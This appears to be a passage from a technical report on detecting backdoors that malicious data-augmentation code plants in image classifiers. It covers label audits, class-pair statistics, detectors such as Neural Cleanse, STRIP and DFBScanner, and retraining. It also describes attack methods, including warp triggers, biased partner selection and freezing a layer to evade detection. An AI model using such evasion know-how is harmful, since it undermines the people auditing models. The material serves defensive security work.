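| Yun and colleagues | Image from a shuffled copy of the batch | One per batch | Mixed label |
| Zhang and colleagues, published code | Image from a second data loader | One per batch | Mixed label |
| Kornia | Random image in the batch, possibly itself | One per image by default | Two labels and a number |

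**Clipped patches.** An audit must use the area of the patch actually pasted. In PyTorch's CutMix, about 72% of the patches drawn with λ = 0.75 on a 32 × 32 image would cross an edge and be clipped, so an audit that used the original λ would flag most untampered batches. PyTorch also rounds the patch's dimensions to whole pixels, which changes the area slightly even when the patch fits. It stores the corrected weight as `lam_adjusted`.

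*CutMix data augmentation for image classification* (Nath, 2021) takes partners from a second, separately shuffled copy of the dataset. The published mixup code works similarly, although Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling a single batch worked equally well. When partners come from outside the batch, the class totals can change without any tampering. If all images share one λ, the correct total is λ times the first batch's total plus (1 − λ) times the partner batch's total, so the team has to log both totals.

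**Mixed losses.** Kornia never forms a mixed label. It returns both hard labels and a number, and the training code calculates a loss for each label and then averages the two losses with that number as the weight. For cross-entropy, this gives the same result as a mixed label. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "ship" 0.2, then

0.8125 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.1875 × (−ln 0.2) ≈ 0.59

and the cross-entropy loss for the label "0.8125 dog, 0.1875 ship" is the same sum. The audit can therefore build the label from the three returned values. It should also cover the loss code, since malicious code there could ignore the correct number and use another.

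The number that Kornia's CutMix returns is, by default, the patch's share of the image, which is 0.1875 in the worked example. With the option `use_correct_lambda`, it is the remaining share, 0.8125, as in the CutMix paper. Kornia's sample loss function for mixup uses the number as the partner's weight. A programmer who turned on the option and reused that function would give the ship a weight of 0.8125, the same result as if an attacker had swapped the weights. The audit should report this error, but the error would not show that anyone had acted maliciously.

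Kornia can also paste more than one patch into an image. The label may then legitimately include three or more classes, and a later patch may cover part of an earlier one. The audit therefore has to accept classes from every logged source image and count how many pixels from each remain in the final image.

### Attacks that leave every label correct

Recomputing the labels cannot detect code that labels its images correctly but chooses the partners, patches or weights to suit an attacker. These choices affect what the model learns. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) writes the mixup loss as a sum with one term for each pair of classes. Code that pairs dogs with airplanes unusually often therefore gives that pair's term more influence.

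Suppose the code pastes a patch in the top left corner whenever the partner is an airplane, and elsewhere for all other partners. A model could learn that a patch in that corner means "airplane" even though every label is correct, but the correct labels also limit this attack. If the patch covers 0.1875 of the image, the model learns to give "airplane" a probability of about 0.1875, which is too low to outweigh "dog". The patch would have to cover about half the image for "airplane" to become the most likely answer, and a trigger that large would be very conspicuous.

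A more capable attacker could choose the settings for their effect on the gradient, as Rance and colleagues did with AugMix. Nobody appears to have tried this with CutMix or mixup, and it would probably be harder. With AugMix, they could adjust 2,688 numbers in a batch of 128 images. With mixup, an attacker could adjust 128 if each image has its own weight, but only one in PyTorch's version. The attacker could also choose which images to mix, but would have to search through possible pairings instead of adjusting them gradually.

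#### Counting class pairs

A team can check for bias in how the code chooses partner images by counting how often it mixes each pair of classes. With ten equally common classes, there are 100 ordered pairs, such as a dog image with an airplane patch. One pass through CIFAR-10 mixes 50,000 images, so each pair should occur about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 20. If dog images received airplane patches 700 times, the count would be about ten standard deviations too high.

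```
for each mixed image whose partner is a different image:
    add 1 to count[class of image, class of partner]
statistic = sum over all pairs of (count - expected)² / expected
if statistic > threshold: report the pairs furthest from expected
```

This is a chi-squared test, a standard way to compare counts with their expected values. For code without a backdoor, the statistic should be about 81 and exceed 103 in only about 5% of passes. The 200 extra dog and airplane pairs, together with the shortfalls they cause in other pairs, would raise it to about 180.

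The program has to leave out images that the code paired with themselves. Random shuffling produces about one such pair per batch, and each adds to the count of same-class pairs. In a pass of 390 batches, they would raise the expected statistic for code without a backdoor to about 108, so the test would give a false alarm more than half the time.

The team should also count how often each image serves as a partner. If the partners are a permutation of each batch, every image should be a partner exactly once per pass, so an attacker could not keep reusing a few helpful images.

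Patches and weights need a similar comparison within each class pair. For mixup with uniformly random weights for each image, the average λ over 500 examples of a pair should be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. An average of 0.55 for dogs and airplanes would be suspicious because it is nearly four standard deviations away, whereas a few of the 100 pairs will be two away by chance. For CutMix, the team can plot patch positions separately for each partner class, which would reveal the airplane patches in the top left corner.

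These counts would miss a bias that depends on something other than class, such as pairing dogs in snow with airplanes in cloud. They would probably also miss an attack that lasts only ten batches, because 1,280 biased pairs spread over several classes could be too few to notice among 50,000. The label-swap test can help detect biases that depend on the labels, but not if the code recognises classes from the images.

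It is safer for a team to make the random choices itself than to leave them to the library. In PyTorch, `make_params` draws the weight and the patch, and `transform` applies them. A team can replace `make_params` with its own reviewed version, which takes its random values from a secret seed, and compare the resulting images with a reference. It can also write the whole augmentation itself. Yun and colleagues describe CutMix in about a dozen lines of pseudocode, so writing and reviewing a new copy may be quicker than auditing the output of someone else's.

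## Testing the trained model when code and labels look clean

Someone who receives a model without its training code can test only the model. The tests below are also useful when the code and labels have passed every check, because a backdoor could still have come from a generator's weights or a biased choice of settings.

### Counting predictions after each transformation

An ordinary transformation can serve as the trigger, so a first test that takes little compute is to try every transformation in the augmentation library. For each one, the tester transforms every image in a clean test set that has the same number of images in each class, then counts how often the model predicts each class.

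```
for each transformation and strength in the library:
    changed = transformation(clean test images)
    for the suspect model and a comparison model:
        count each pair (true class, predicted class) on changed
    report any class that only the suspect model favours
```

The effect should be easy to see. The rotation backdoor built by Rance and colleagues sent every rotated CIFAR-10 image to class 0, compared with about 10% in a normal model. That 10% is a single baseline for all transformations, so it does not show how a normal model treats rotated images. The test needs a comparison model because a clean model that never saw rotated or inverted images in training may also favour some class.

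With an effect this large, 200 images are enough. A normal model should assign about 20 of them to class 0, with a standard deviation of about 4, and a backdoored one would assign nearly all of them. Nobody has shown whether a backdoor trained on 45° rotations also responds to 40°, so the tester should use small steps. Testing 72 angles, 5° apart, takes 14,400 predictions, less than a third of one pass through the training set. A trigger could also combine two transformations. Testing all 870 ordered pairs from a library of 30 would take 174,000 predictions.

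The tester should record both the true and predicted classes, because an attacker can make the model assign different images to different wrong classes. In this invented example, a clean model classifies 90% of rotated images correctly.

| What the backdoor does to rotated images | Share predicted "airplane" | Accuracy on rotated images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 10% | 90% |
| Turns every class into airplane | 100% | 10% |
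| Turns each class into the next one | 10% | 0% |
| Turns only dogs into airplanes | About 20% | About 81% |

The test misses any trigger that is not in the library, including the patterns used in the DAGAN and AugMix attacks and the secret warps in Flareon. A library may well include random warps, but these are very unlikely to resemble the particular tables of shifts that activate Flareon's backdoor.

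A team that still has the augmentation code and its saved state can use the code to apply any hidden trigger. The team passes the test images through the suspect augmentation with every label set to "airplane", then gives the results to the model. Flareon would apply the airplane warp to 80% of the images, and the model should classify about 80% of the whole set as airplanes. Setting every label to "ship" should produce about 80% ships. With ordinary rotation or blur, the predictions would not depend on the labels. This test is an inference from Flareon's design. It would not reveal the AugMix attack, whose trigger never appears in the code's output.

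### Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning

Researchers have developed many defences for cases where the trigger is unknown. Qin and colleagues tested Flareon against three well-known ones.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class. It searches for a pattern *p* and a small mask *m* such that the model assigns the blended image (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p* to that class for most images *x* from other classes. If nine classes need a mask of about 60 pixels but "airplane" needs only 9, that outlier suggests a backdoor. A warp changes each image differently, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the method can miss warped and blended triggers. Neural Cleanse failed to detect Flareon's constant random warps. Learned warps looked more anomalous, especially the smallest ones, perhaps because the limit on their size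 concentrates the movement in one region. Neural Cleanse may therefore be best at detecting the warps that are hardest to find by comparing pixels. Flareon also gives every class a trigger, so there may be no single outlier.

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with several other images and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. Blending a dog photo with pictures of ships and cats normally makes the model uncertain, so entropy is high. If the photo carries a strong trigger, the model may keep predicting "airplane" with confidence, so low entropy is suspicious. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) sets the threshold to flag 5% of clean inputs. Flareon's entropy distribution was similar to a clean model's, perhaps because blending obscures a slight warp. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor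 Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) adds that checks on individual inputs can confuse a backdoor with ordinary model uncertainty. STRIP also can't find a backdoor until it receives an input containing the trigger.

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. The team runs clean images through the model, deletes neurons that stay inactive, and briefly trains the remaining network on clean data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) explains that the method assumes inactive neurons probably serve the backdoor. With Flareon, pruning could reduce clean accuracy faster than attack success. If the model uses the same neurons to recognise warps and ordinary edges, deleting them would damage both abilities.

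Qin and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to weaken the influence of a trigger. They tested versions of Flareon that warped between 50% and 90% of the training images. Attack success stayed above 96% for every version, while clean accuracy fell from 92.24% with 50% of the images warped to 63.72% with 90% warped.

### Newer detectors and warp triggers

Neither of the papers below tested Flareon. The closest available evidence on how newer detectors would handle it comes from their 2025 and 2026 tests on WaNet, an earlier attack that also uses a slight warp. Unlike Flareon, WaNet normally changes the labels of its poisoned images and has one target class.

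*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) adds a method called CSO to several detectors, including MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for an input that maximises the gap between that class's score and the next highest. An unusually large gap suggests a backdoor, but a class with very distinctive features can produce one too. CSO uses ten clean images per class to learn the normal features, then steers the search away from them, so the remaining gap should come mainly from the trigger.

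The evaluation used ten clean CIFAR-10 models and ten trained with each backdoor. Each detector ran five times on each model, and a detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class.

| Detector | Clean models wrongly flagged | Warp backdoor that affects every class | Warp backdoor that affects one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 26% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 54% | 14% |
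| UNICORN | 48% | 56% | 18% |
| MMBD | 14% | 90% | 0% |
| MMBD with CSO | 4% | 88% | 20% |

MMBD was good at detecting a warp that made the model classify images from every class as the target. No detector in the table found more than a fifth of the backdoors that affected only one class. The tests were deliberately hard because the attacker poisoned only as many images as the attack needed, which was 5% for WaNet. Yang and colleagues report much better detection at higher poisoning rates. Malicious augmentation code can easily poison more than 5% of images, which might make its backdoors easier to detect.

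Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, describe DFBScanner, which examines only the model's last layer and needs no images. That layer calculates the score for class *k* as

*z*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **f** + *b*ₖ

where **f** is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image, and **w**ₖ and *b*ₖ are the weights and bias for that class. A backdoor has to raise the target's score whenever the trigger appears, so training often leaves unusual weights or an unusual bias for that class. DFBScanner combines up to 62 measures of such anomalies and compares the result with the average for clean models.

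DFBScanner detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. Neural Cleanse detected 45.33% and wrongly flagged 13.81%. The benchmark included WaNet, but the paper gives no separate figure for it. In a larger test, DFBScanner did worse on CIFAR-10, detecting 90.16% of backdoored models and wrongly flagging 7.14% of clean ones.

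DFBScanner detected all 120 models with backdoors in which every class was a target, a result particularly relevant to Flareon. But those attacks, unlike Flareon, used false labels, so Flareon might change the last layer differently.

The detector also needs thresholds, which Yu and colleagues set using 160 clean models and 864 backdoored ones. They found that an attacker could evade it by training a clean model, then freezing its last layer while adding the backdoor, which cut detection on CIFAR-10 to 11.7%. Ordinary augmentation code cannot do this because it has no access to the victim's model.

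Results from one benchmark may not carry over to another. MMBD found only 33.33% of the CIFAR-10 backdoors in the smaller of these two tests, which covered more model designs than Yang and colleagues used. A team should test a detector on models of its own design, with backdoors it has planted, before trusting a negative result.

### Whether strong augmentation removes backdoors

Some experiments suggest that strong augmentation can prevent a model from learning a backdoor. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, put a 4 × 4 pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs per setting instead of four. Gao (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack Via Prerequisite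 Transformation*, tested both correct and false labels. The last three columns give attack success rates.

| Experiment | Poisoned images | Labels | No defence | CutMix | mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgnia and colleagues, 2020 | All of the target class | Correct | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Borgnia and colleagues, 2020 | 10% of the target class | Correct | 57% | 23% | 42% |
| Borgnia and colleagues, 2021 | All of the target class | Correct | 98.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% |
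| Borgnia and colleagues, 2021 | 10% of the target class | Correct | 45.6% | 7.0% | 23.9% |
| Gao | 2,500 | Correct | 81.58% | 41.59% | 67.01% |
| Gao | 2,500 | False | 95.71% | 83.89% | 90.62% |

The 2021 paper explains that CutMix often produces pieces of target-class images without the patch, so the model has to learn the class's normal features too. This also raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2%. Mixup leaves the whole patch faintly visible, which may be why it had no effect when every image in the class had a patch.

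This explanation also suggests why CutMix did so little against false labels. If a ship with a patch is labelled "bird", its normal features are still those of a ship, so only the patch explains the label. Gao's experiments give one figure per setting, and the models' clean accuracy was only about 80% without a defence, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the contrast between correct and false labels.

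An attacker who knows about the defence can also prepare for it. The 2020 paper tested a different kind of poisoning, which makes a model misclassify one chosen image and needs no trigger. Blending four images at a time cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. When the attacker prepared the poison using a model trained with the same augmentation, the success rate rose to 55%.

Augmentation can make poisoning worse. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026) studied point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. They removed half the points from some training objects, then trained one classifier on the damaged data and another on new objects from a GAN that had learned from that data. With 40% of the objects damaged, the attack raised the share of missed objects by 5.8 percentage points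 without the GAN and 17.6 with it, averaged over five runs. The experiment had no trigger, so it doesn't show whether a generator also amplifies backdoors.

All of these experiments used benign augmentation code. The defence is weaker when the augmentation is malicious, because the code can poison images after CutMix has run or exempt poisoned images from it. CutMix can also cut away a small patch trigger, but not all of a rotation or warp that covers the whole image. If an upright dog covers a quarter of a rotated ship labelled "airplane", the visible part of the ship is still rotated, and "airplane" still has three quarters of the label. CutMix can also be the trigger, as in the version by Rance and colleagues.

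Strong augmentation makes Flareon more effective, so a team that added it as a precaution would strengthen the backdoor. The attack success rate was 65.91% without it, 94.12% with RandAugment and 97.01% with AutoAugment.

### Retraining with a reference implementation

A more dependable option is to train a new model, replacing the suspect augmentation code with a trusted reference implementation. The new model must start from fresh weights, or from pretrained weights that the team trusts, because training the suspect model further could leave the backdoor in place. Everything else should stay the same, including the dataset, model design and number of epochs.

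The new model can serve as the comparison model in the transformation test. If the old model classifies every rotated image as an airplane and the new one does not, the augmentation is the likely cause. If both models do, the team should look for false labels in the stored dataset or malicious code elsewhere in the environment.

Retraining also works as a remedy when the comparison finds nothing. A model trained with Flareon and one trained without it could behave almost identically on every image the team tries, because the team does not have the warps that trigger the backdoor. The new model would still be free of the backdoor because it never trained on those warps, provided the reference code, data and environment are all clean. If the pipeline used a learned generator, the team would have to leave it out or train its own.

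#### Cost

Replacing a model requires another full training run, which is 300 passes through the data for a CIFAR-10 model like those of Rance and colleagues. Adding a mixing method lengthens training, by about 20% for CutMix and 49% for mixup in Gao's tests with false labels.

A shorter training run may be enough for a comparison. Even with CutMix or mixup, Gao's false-label backdoor was strong after about five of 30 passes. But a five-pass test would have missed the malicious AugMix, which began its attack after ten clean passes.

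#### Random variation between runs

Two untampered training runs never produce quite the same model. They start from different random weights and process the images in a different order, and using the same seed does not remove all the differences.

Small differences in clean accuracy are weak evidence of a backdoor. Qin and colleagues trained Flareon models with five seeds per setting and reported that clean accuracy varied by 0.08 to 0.32 percentage points. The rotation backdoor changed clean accuracy by only 0.23 points, in the attacker's favour.

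Training each version more times makes smaller differences easier to distinguish from chance. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a gap of 0.5 could easily be chance. With five runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and a gap of 0.5 is nearly four times that. Even then, the gap might come from a harmless difference, such as how the two libraries fill in the corners of rotated images.

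The direction of the errors is more informative. Two models without backdoors will disagree about some rotated images, but the disagreements should be spread over several classes. If nearly all the disagreements involve images that only the old model classifies as "airplane", random variation is an unlikely explanation.

### What to do after a positive finding

A positive result from a detector doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. In its larger test, DFBScanner found 97.22% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.19% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector with those rates would flag about 42 clean models for each backdoored one. A team should take the following steps, which are based on how the attacks work.

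1. Stop using the model for anything important, but keep it, along with the code, weight files, logs and a copy of the environment. Flareon's warps, for example, may exist only in the saved state.
2. Repeat the test with new images and a comparison model. If a detector named a suspicious class, check which transformations push images towards it.
3. Look for the source. If rotated images become airplanes, start with the rotation code and the labels it returns. If reading finds nothing, train one model with the suspect augmentation in a clean environment and another with the reference in the old environment. The backdoor should follow whichever part causes it.
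4. Rebuild the environment from reviewed packages and replace any credentials it contained, because code that could alter training could also have stolen them.
5. Retrain with the reference implementation and repeat the test that found the backdoor. If the team has recovered the trigger, it should measure the attack success rate on both the old and new models.
6. Check every other model that used the same version of the library, and any model that started from the affected one's weights or learned from its predictions. Report the package to its maintainers and to the index that distributes it, so that other users can check theirs.
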